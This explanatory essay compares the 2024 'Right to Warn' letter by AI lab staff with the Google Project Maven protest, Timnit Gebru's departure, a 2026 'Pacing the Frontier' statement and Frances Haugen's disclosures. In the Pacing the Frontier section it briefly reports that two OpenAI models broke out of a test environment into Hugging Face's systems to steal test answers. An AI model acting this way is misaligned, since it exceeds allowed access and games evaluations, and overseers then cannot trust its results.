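# The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter compared with earlier tech employee activism and whistleblowing

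## What the 2024 letter asked for

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses information about wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or the public. Employee activists work together to press their employer to change what it does, through letters, petitions or resignations. A well-known example of activism in the technology industry is the 2018 letter in which Google employees asked the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon artificial intelligence contract. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, became a well-known whistleblower in 2021 after passing internal company documents to regulators and the press.

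On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Like an activist petition, it is a collective demand addressed to employers, but its subject is whistleblowing. The signatories wanted frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to let insiders raise concerns about risk without retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of earned pay. The letter contains almost no inside information. The signatories were asking for conditions under which they or their colleagues could safely provide some.

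### OpenAI's exit agreements

The letter followed a dispute over the exit papers that OpenAI gave departing staff. The papers contained confidentiality terms, which forbid revealing an employer's non-public information and are routine in technology jobs, and non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticising the company even with public information. According to IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024), which summarised an investigation by Vox, people who signed promised not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives and to keep the agreement itself secret. Those who refused, or who signed and then broke the terms, stood to lose their vested equity (the stake in the company that they had already earned), a threat that was unusual even in Silicon Valley.

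Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on governance and forecasting, resigned in April 2024 and would not sign. He later said he had 60 days to sign or lose his equity, in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #8*. Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, put the equity's value at about $1.7 million, while *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, puts it at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that it was about 85% of his family's net worth.

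Vox published the terms on 17 May. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In the post, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces, Altman said he was embarrassed and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then obtained company documents that cast doubt on his account. Gizmodo reported that Altman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had signed some of the equity provisions, and that some employees had only a week to decide. Altman may not have read the provisions he signed, but that would be a poor excuse for not knowing about them.

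On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a statement to CNBC that Quartz carried, the company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to free former staff from existing ones, unless the obligation was mutual. One former employee, Jeremy Schlatter, received the release but then noticed that the old agreement still barred any mention of its own existence. Schlatter had to ask OpenAI's human resources department for permission to say that the agreement had ever applied.

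By the time the letter appeared, OpenAI had already given up the non-disparagement clause that caused the scandal. The confidentiality agreements remained, and Kokotajlo was still bound by the one signed on joining. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to the AI evaluation group METR, argued that these agreements were the larger obstacle. In comments that thezvi collected, Barnes explained that they already cover anything a person observed inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause only matters for criticism based on public information.

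### The argument and the four principles

The signatories begin by saying that advanced AI carries serious risks, which the companies, governments and outside experts have all acknowledged. They hope that scientists, policymakers and the public can guide the companies towards reducing those risks. But the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories do not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" can change this. Readers in June 2024 had a recent example in OpenAI, whose nonprofit board had dismissed Altman in November 2023. He was back within five days, and most of the board then left.

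AI companies know a good deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. According to the signatories, the companies have only weak obligations to share any of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from voicing concerns to anyone except the company that may be at fault. The signatories claim that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks in question are not yet regulated. Some signatories also feared retaliation.

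Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, gave a more concrete example. OpenAI had published a Preparedness Framework, a set of commitments on testing its models for dangerous abilities. If commercial pressure left the testing team too little time to do the work properly, the company would have broken a public promise but perhaps no law. An employee who noticed could complain only to the company, and the public would have no way of finding out.

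A great deal in this argument hangs on the absence of a regulator. If a competent public body could receive confidential reports and act on them, the case for going to the press would shrink considerably, and the signatories' demands reflect that. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
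2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees take concerns to the same bodies or to the public, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

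In the principle on confidential information, the signatories accept that nobody should release confidential material unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public."

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought this a serious mistake. Achiam supported some form of whistleblower protection, but argued that disclosing a frontier laboratory's secrets can itself be dangerous, and that the principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose on their own judgement. Achiam added that laboratory leaders had long let their staff worry publicly about AI risk on the understanding that nobody leaked, and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if that understanding broke down. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, a rival developer,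 disagreed on the last point, saying that colleagues there had sought out Askell's ethical concerns before launches, knowing that these might cause a delay.

Two signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, explained that the aim was to get companies to build a reporting process that people would use. A company has little reason to build one unless employees are free to go public when it doesn't. Mowshowitz accepted this logic but concluded that the fourth principle went too far as written. He preferred that people who break confidentiality in an emergency accept the consequences.

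"Carte blanche" overstates what the letter would let employees disclose once a company has a working process for raising concerns. It is a fairer description of the period before then, when the employee alone would decide which confidential facts the public needed. The signatories did not propose anyone to judge whether a company's process was adequate.

### Who signed

Seven people signed by name and six anonymously. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI.

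| Employer and status in June 2024 | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

The named former OpenAI employees were Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Ziegler and Carroll Wainwright. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, formerly of Anthropic, still worked at Google DeepMind and was the only named signatory then employed at any of the companies concerned.

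No current OpenAI employee signed by name. This fits the signatories' claim that staff feared retaliation, although anonymity does not show whether the fear was justified. Nanda, by contrast, had nothing to warn about at either employer and signed partly to make clear that the demands applied to every frontier laboratory. The OpenAI signatories were a small fraction of the people who had worked there, so the letter is weak evidence of what most of them thought.

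Three prominent AI researchers from outside the companies endorsed the letter: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

### Present harms and a released product

The risks listed in the letter range from problems that were already public concerns in 2024 to dangers still to come. The list starts with "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities", followed by manipulation and misinformation, then loss of control and possible human extinction. Hilton did not think the issues belonged to one kind of harm, and hoped for support from researchers on algorithmic fairness as well as from people worried about catastrophe. Commentators often described the letter only as a warning about future dangers. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a 'Right To Warn' About Looming Trouble*, for instance, traced the departures from OpenAI's safety teams to unease that the company might overlook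 such dangers. That is a fair account of Kokotajlo's motives, since he resigned after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly in building artificial general intelligence, or AI systems generally smarter than humans.

The one specific complaint in the press coverage also concerned a product that people had already used. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted the same day.

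Microsoft later withdrew the denial. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to Altman on 8 August that it had done so after a former OpenAI employee's report and press scrutiny. They cited Microsoft's admission that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) dates Microsoft's confirmation to April 2026, after an investigation by The New Yorker, but the congressional letter shows that Microsoft had confirmed it by August 2024.

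The test took place in India in 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review systems before release, but Microsoft went ahead without its clearance. According to Windows Central, which cited a Wall Street Journal report, an employee told an independent member of OpenAI's board about the test after a board meeting that Altman had attended. Madhyamam added that Altman had not mentioned the test at the meeting. Hilton later said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". The complaint alleged that a safety check had been skipped on a system that real users had tried, so it did not depend on a forecast.

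### The complaint that specifics were missing

Casey Newton, the journalist who writes Platformer, sympathized with insiders who warn about problems before they happen but found the letter thin. He counted the Bing allegation, which Microsoft was still denying at that point, as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article. His broader criticism was that people who sign such letters do not connect their fears to their own companies' products and decisions, and have "surprisingly little to say" about what safe development would look like.

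Newton also gave the obvious reply that the signatories' agreements with their employers forbade them to say more. Kokotajlo made the same point on Hard Fork, a podcast Newton co-hosts, calling it "tricky" to give details while still under confidentiality obligations. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the OpenAI group without charge and had earlier represented Haugen. He told Gazetteer SF that Kokotajlo was free to talk, but that the former employees still worried about liability.

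In the same podcast, however, Kokotajlo said that public information is enough to understand the danger of artificial general intelligence, without OpenAI's secrets. This considerably weakens the confidentiality defence. If the evidence for the general danger is public, no contract prevented the signatories from setting it out, and OpenAI had by then promised to stop enforcing the clauses that would have penalised them for doing so. Achiam's remark that laboratory staff had always discussed AI risk openly supports this. Describing what safe development would involve does not require trade secrets either. On the day the letter appeared, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published 165 pages on the path to superintelligence and its dangers, and Newton preferred his work to the letter.

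The defence is stronger for claims about what a company did, as the India test shows. In November 2022 a user in India posted on Microsoft's public support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the exchange still online three months later, though it could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Anyone could read about the chatbot's strange behaviour, but no one could have learned from the forum that Microsoft was testing GPT-4 in India or that the joint safety board had not cleared the test. Achiam's narrower alternative, a right to discuss risk without revealing confidential material, would probably not have covered disclosing those facts.

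Newton's criticism is right about AI risk in general, on which the letter could have said much more. The criticism was premature on company conduct, because the one allegation that looked weak in June was substantially confirmed by August.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not directly dispute the principles. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". She said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. A Google spokesman declined to comment.

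OpenAI later told senators that the hotline had opened in March 2024, before the letter was published. The hotline partly met the second principle, but the signatories had asked for verifiable anonymity and for a way to reach regulators and an independent organisation as well as the board. Ziegler told CNN that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments under such commercial pressure. In August, Warren and Trahan asked Altman how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had penalised anyone who used it.

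## Mass letters by employees, from Project Maven onward

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to a Pentagon contract, and Google agreed to give up the contract within three months of the first press reports. The 2024 letter had thirteen signatories, too few to worry their employers by threatening to leave.

### Google's part in Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set it up on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The software was meant to find objects in the footage and flag them for a person to examine. The department said its immediate focus was 38 classes of objects, especially for the fight against Islamic State.

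Google won a share of Project Maven in 2017 through another firm, ECS Federal, under an agreement that barred press releases unless both sides consented. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google's engineers were building tools to detect, classify and, to a limited extent, track objects. In October 2017 a Google team visited an Air Force base to meet the analysts who would test the tools. Google maintained that it was only providing open-source software, which the military could have used anyway. The internal timeline The Intercept obtained describes something closer to a custom product, with engineers improving the interface and considering harder uses at the customer's request.

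Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the Project Maven contract was worth "only" $9 million. In internal emails, Google's share was $15 million over the first 18 months and was expected to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. In the same emails, Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief scientist, warned that any hint of AI weapons would be "red meat to the media". Many employees first heard of the project in late February 2018, shortly before the press did.

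### The letter to Sundar Pichai

The staff letter, addressed to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, became public on 4 April 2018. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported that more than 3,100 people had signed it, including dozens of senior engineers. The letter, reprinted in full in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, demands that Google cancel Maven immediately and that it publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

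The signatories object to helping with surveillance and "potentially lethal outcomes", but they spend more of the letter on Google than on the people drones might kill. They appeal to the motto "don't be evil" and to the trust of billions of users. They also warn that the contract will damage the brand and make it harder to hire good people, which gave Pichai a commercial reason to agree even if he saw nothing wrong with the project. They argue that Microsoft's and Amazon's involvement in Maven doesn't excuse Google's, because Google's history and reach set it apart.

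Greene had assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the technology, "it could easily be used to assist in these tasks." They were predicting what a customer would later do with a lawful product, and they offered no evidence that anyone had misused it yet. They were right about where the programme was going. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article on *Project Maven*, the Pentagon credits the programme with targeting support for American airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024. Google had left Maven years before, so the strikes do not show that its code helped to choose targets.

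A company spokesman said that most people had signed before Google had a chance to explain the project, according to the New York Times report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Employees kept signing the letter after Google explained the project. Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 signatures in May, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) gives a higher count.

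By then about a dozen employees were resigning in protest. They told Gizmodo that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and that an ethics policy promised within weeks had not appeared. Some thought Google should do no military work at all. Hundreds of academics backed the staff in their own letter, described in Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military*. The academics went further than the staff, asking Google to support a ban on autonomous weapons.

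### What Google gave up, and for how long

On 1 June 2018 Greene told a staff meeting that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), she said the backlash had been bad for the company. The letter's own effect is hard to judge, because the resignations were already in the news and The Intercept had published the emails about the contract's true size the day before.

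The concession was also smaller than the first demand. Google worked on Maven until March 2019. The Intercept (2019) then obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior executive, told staff that an unnamed company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers.

Google responded to the second demand in June 2018 with a set of AI principles. It promised not to build weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The company would continue to work with the military in areas including cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Staff had asked for a ban on building any warfare technology, and wanted it to cover contractors too. Google's wording might well allow a system that labels drone footage for a human analyst,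 since the system's main purpose is arguably to observe.

The principles affected at least one decision. Google declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reported that the company said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, although it also lacked some of the necessary security clearances.

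In February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful purpose" as the limit on military use of their models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon threatened to label it a supply chain risk. Before the Pentagon acted on that threat, staff at Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted over 450 signatures, almost 400 from Google. The Pentagon later applied the label to Anthropic, and both Google and OpenAI signed deals with the Pentagon despite the letter.

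The journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against the company's military deal when news of it leaked, and that the number later reached about 1,000. Management told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military. The contract says that Google's technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but legal experts thought Google could not enforce this wording. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said that Google would even have to remove technical safeguards if they blocked a lawful use.

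Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, gave several reasons why staff were in a weaker position. Layoffs had made people easier to replace, and executives hoped that AI would replace some of them. Google had also shut down the internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that employees used for organising. In 2026 Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. The 2018 signatories had rejected the same argument, but an engineer who leaves over military work now has fewer large AI developers to go to.

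### Numbers and inside knowledge

The 2018 letter and the 2024 letter differ in most of the ways that matter to an employer.

| | Google staff, 2018 | Right to Warn, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Cancel a project and rule out similar work | Let insiders speak about risk |
| Addressee | One chief executive | Every frontier AI company |
| Source of power | Thousands of current staff | What a few people knew |
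| Risk to signers | Standing at work, perhaps a job | Lawsuits, earned equity, future jobs |

Both letters concerned lawful conduct and the harm it might cause. The Google staff objected to a specific contract with an expiry date, so Pichai could give them what they wanted by letting it lapse. But no single decision would remove the dangers that worried the 2024 signatories, so it makes sense that they asked for a procedure for raising concerns.

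The table overstates the contrast between numbers and knowledge, because the Maven protest also depended on people who leaked. Without them, most of the staff would not have known that Google was working on drones, and Greene's figure of $9 million would have gone unchallenged. In 2018 the leaks and the signatures supported each other, whereas the signatories of 2024 had knowledge without the numbers. Most of them had also already left their companies, so they could not threaten to stop work.

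Signing has probably become riskier since 2018, when Google still had a reputation for letting employees challenge its decisions. SpaceX dismissed organisers of a staff letter criticising Elon Musk (Fortune, 2022). In 2024, Google fired more than two dozen people after sit-ins over Israeli military contracts, according to TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs*. The same article reports that only about 270 of the more than 450 signatories to a later petition, against contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency, gave their names.

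### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper that warned about lawful technology. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others, argued that ever larger language models would consume a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from the web and produce fluent text that readers mistook for understanding. The paper revealed no wrongdoing and broke no law. Managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. She asked who had objected and why, and said that without an answer she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and also complained about an email she had sent to colleagues. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, maintained that she had resigned and that the paper ignored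 relevant work. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a petition in her support, which called for an explanation of how managers had handled the paper and a commitment to research integrity. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff, but Gebru did not return.

### Pacing the Frontier

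On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control. They said that society might need more time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

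The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). One version of its page lists 1,171, and the number was 1,324 by 2 August, when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. They were a small minority of the workforce. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who divided early signatures by staff numbers on LinkedIn and got 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google.

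The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Unlike the signatories of 2018, they could point to something that had already gone wrong. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test.

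OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributes the help to OpenAI researchers, so it is unclear how far management was involved.

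The statement drew several criticisms. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, welcomed it but called it "softpedaling". He thought that engineers with such doubts about a bridge would close it. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice, so supporters never had to defend a particular method. The AI Daily Brief listed suspicions that the companies wanted rules that suited them, and accusations of naivety about China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political commentator Dave Karpf (2026) doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Karpf was answering a later essay by Amodei, but his doubt applies to the statement too.

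Critics also complained that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The signatories reply that a company that slows down alone only lets a less careful rival take the lead. That is plausible for a long slowdown but less convincing for a short one, since Altman said OpenAI had paused its own model training after the Hugging Face breach.

### Dissent with the employer's approval

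A reader of thezvi commented that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought Altman back. *Pacing the Frontier* put no such pressure on Anthropic, whose chief executive signed it, and little on OpenAI. At those two companies it was closer to joint lobbying than to employee activism. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought it very useful for lobbying, because officials can point to a credible public signal to justify acting.

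It was more like dissent at Google and Meta, where staff took a public position that their employers had not endorsed. Some personal comments also went well beyond the agreed text, in ways few employers would welcome. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development.

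No current OpenAI employee signed the 2024 letter by name, whereas Trask counted 350 signatures from OpenAI on the 2026 statement. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed both. Joshua Achiam, who had thought the 2024 letter a serious mistake, signed the new one. He had objected to the release of confidential material, and the 2026 statement contains none. It also accuses no company of wrongdoing. Staff could evidently warn about future AI under their own names when their managers agreed with the warning, but reporting that one's own employer has skipped a safety test is much harder. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over their handling of sensitive information. "We Will Not Be Divided" is better evidence of how safe employees felt disagreeing with management, because it pressed Google and OpenAI on a decision that was still open, and about half of its signatories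 withheld their names.

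## Frances Haugen and the use of internal documents

Frances Haugen acted alone, and her influence came from the company files she took. She joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager and worked first on civic misinformation, then on counter-espionage. Before leaving in May 2021, she took thousands of internal documents, according to The Washington Post's *Facebook whistleblower alleges executives misled investors about climate, covid hoaxes*. CNN's *Facebook whistleblower testifies company ‘is operating in the shadows’* reports that they totaled tens of thousands of pages.

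Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit, filed eight complaints for Haugen with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors (Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*). The Wall Street Journal used the documents for a ten-part series, *The Facebook Files*, and at first kept its source anonymous. Haugen identified herself on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October 2021 (Cullen, *Like. Share. Repost. Harm?*) and testified before a Senate subcommittee two days later.

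Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, told the senators that "almost no one outside of Facebook knows what happens inside Facebook". The signatories of the 2024 letter made the same argument about AI companies. They wanted employees to be free to speak, whereas Haugen mainly asked for independent researchers to get full access to Facebook's data.

During the hearing, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that Haugen had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had "no direct knowledge of the topic", as quoted in NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021). This objection matters much less because she brought the company's research, which other people can read. It would be serious if she had offered only her own impressions.

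### The survey of teenage girls

The best-known finding in the documents was the headline of a 2019 slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Facebook later released the slides as *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, adding comments that explain how the survey worked.

The researchers asked Instagram users aged 13 and over whether they had experienced problems such as loneliness or family stress in the past 30 days. Each person answered six yes-or-no questions, chosen at random, none of which mentioned Instagram. Anyone who answered yes at least once got follow-up questions about one of those problems, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no effect. Fewer than 150 teenage girls in six countries answered this follow-up question about body image.

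Of those girls, 22% said that Instagram made them feel better about their body image and 45.5% said that it made no difference, according to *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). That leaves about a third who felt worse, or fewer than fifty girls. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of at least seven percentage points.

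Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, objected that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body image problems, not all teenage girls. This is correct, but it applies more to Facebook's own slide than to the Journal, which did mention, in the sentence Raychoudhury quotes, that the research was about "teen girls who experience the issues". Raychoudhury added that on the other 11 problems more girls thought Instagram had helped than thought it had hurt.

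The company also stressed that the survey recorded opinions and could not measure cause and effect. Yet in the same post Raychoudhury wrote that the slide "shows that Instagram helps many teens who are struggling". By the company's own reasoning, the survey could show neither that Instagram harmed girls nor that it helped them.

Researchers with no stake in the dispute also thought the data were weak. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that most teenagers will say social media is bad for them when asked, because they have heard it so often. Her study of 2,100 participants found little or no connection between phone use and measures of distress. Another leaked finding was that 6% of American and 13% of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Those percentages came from 16 people in a survey of more than 2,500.

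The documents are poor evidence of how much harm Instagram did, but much better evidence of what Facebook's staff were telling one another while the company played down the problem in public, which is what Haugen needed to show for her legal case.

### Turning social harm into a securities case

Much of what worried Haugen was not clearly illegal. Her lawyers therefore relied on Facebook's duty, "as a publicly traded company", not to lie to its investors, according to Denzer's *Facebook (FB) whistleblower Frances Haugen has filed multiple complaints with the SEC*. The legal site Just Security reviewed all eight complaints, each of which contrasts Facebook's public statements with its internal records.

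| Subject | Facebook in public | Internal records, as Haugen's complaints present them |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | Mark Zuckerberg did not believe the platform harmed children | Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls |
| Prominent accounts | The rules applied to everyone | Facebook reviewed less than 10% of content from accounts on a special list |
| News feed | A 2018 change put friends and family first | The change helped outrage and misinformation to spread |
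| Hate speech | Facebook removed about 94% | It removed as little as 3–5% |
| Advertising | 5–10% of users were duplicate accounts | Advertisers paid as if each account were a separate person |

Some of these contradictions are smaller than they look. Facebook's transparency reports gave a percentage of the hate speech the company had identified, while the internal figure was a percentage of all hate speech on the platform. Both figures could be accurate, but an investor who heard only the first would have had a very favorable impression of Facebook's moderation.

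A false statement to investors must also be material, meaning it could be expected to influence a decision to trade or vote shares. Haugen's complaint about teenagers gave three reasons why the statements were material: families who learned the truth might leave, which would cut advertising revenue; some investors would avoid the company on ethical grounds; and others would worry about new regulation.

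David Rosenfeld, a former SEC enforcement official, said in Fox Business' *Facebook Whistleblower's Claims Test SEC's Reach* that this was traditionally "not the kind of thing the SEC would be looking at". He thought the agency would be more interested in the claim that Facebook had hidden a fall in its number of young American users. But there was a precedent for a broader approach. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC allegations that it failed to disclose the misuse of user data by Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm.

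Haugen also gained some legal protection by going to the SEC. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, forbids companies to retaliate against people who report to the agency. It also entitles whistleblowers to an award if their original information leads to successful enforcement. Awards had reached $500 million by 2020, according to Just Security. This protection is violation-based, meaning it covers only reports of suspected breaches of a law or rule.

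Haugen's disclosure to journalists made the Instagram research famous, but it was also her least protected disclosure, because whistleblower protections may not have covered it. The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck warned that Facebook could still sue her over those documents for breaking a non-disclosure agreement or misappropriating trade secrets.

### Private companies and forecasts

An employee of OpenAI or Anthropic would have found Haugen's method harder to use in 2024 because both companies were privately held. A private company can still commit fraud by lying to investors, but it does not publish the regular reports and investor calls that Haugen's lawyers could compare with Facebook's internal research.

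Forecasts of harm are also a weak basis for a complaint to the SEC. Securities lawyers told the Journal, in the report that Fox Business carried, that long-term risks are speculative and hard to quantify, and that companies usually cover them with broadly worded warnings. Anthropic has since published such a warning in its filing for a stock market listing, which said that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity", according to a headline listed with The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). An employee who told the SEC that AI might kill everyone would only be repeating what the company had already told investors. A complaint would have a better chance if the company had told investors that it had completed a safety test and the employee could show that it had not.

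Haugen also made forecasts. She told the Senate that Facebook put profit before safety every day and that "without action, this will continue", and she urged Congress to act while there was still time. Her warning therefore differs from the 2024 letter in degree. She predicted more of the harm that she believed her documents already showed, while the most serious danger listed in the letter, human extinction, cannot have happened before.

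### From Haugen's lawyer to the SEC complaint about OpenAI

Lawrence Lessig, who had represented Haugen, was acting for 15 former OpenAI employees by mid-June 2024, up from 10 a week earlier. Haugen had already released her documents and needed protection from the consequences, whereas the OpenAI group wanted to know what they could safely say. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, so an employer cannot make departing workers sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their options. He was considering both a lawsuit and new legislation.

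A few weeks later, OpenAI whistleblowers went to the SEC themselves. A letter of 1 July 2024 to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, refers to a formal complaint they had recently filed. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that they wanted the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators. According to The Washington Post (2024), which obtained the seven-page letter, they alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have penalised staff who warned federal regulators about the company. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported that they asked the commissioners to immediately approve an investigation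 into these past agreements. Because the whistleblowers were anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether they had also signed the June letter.

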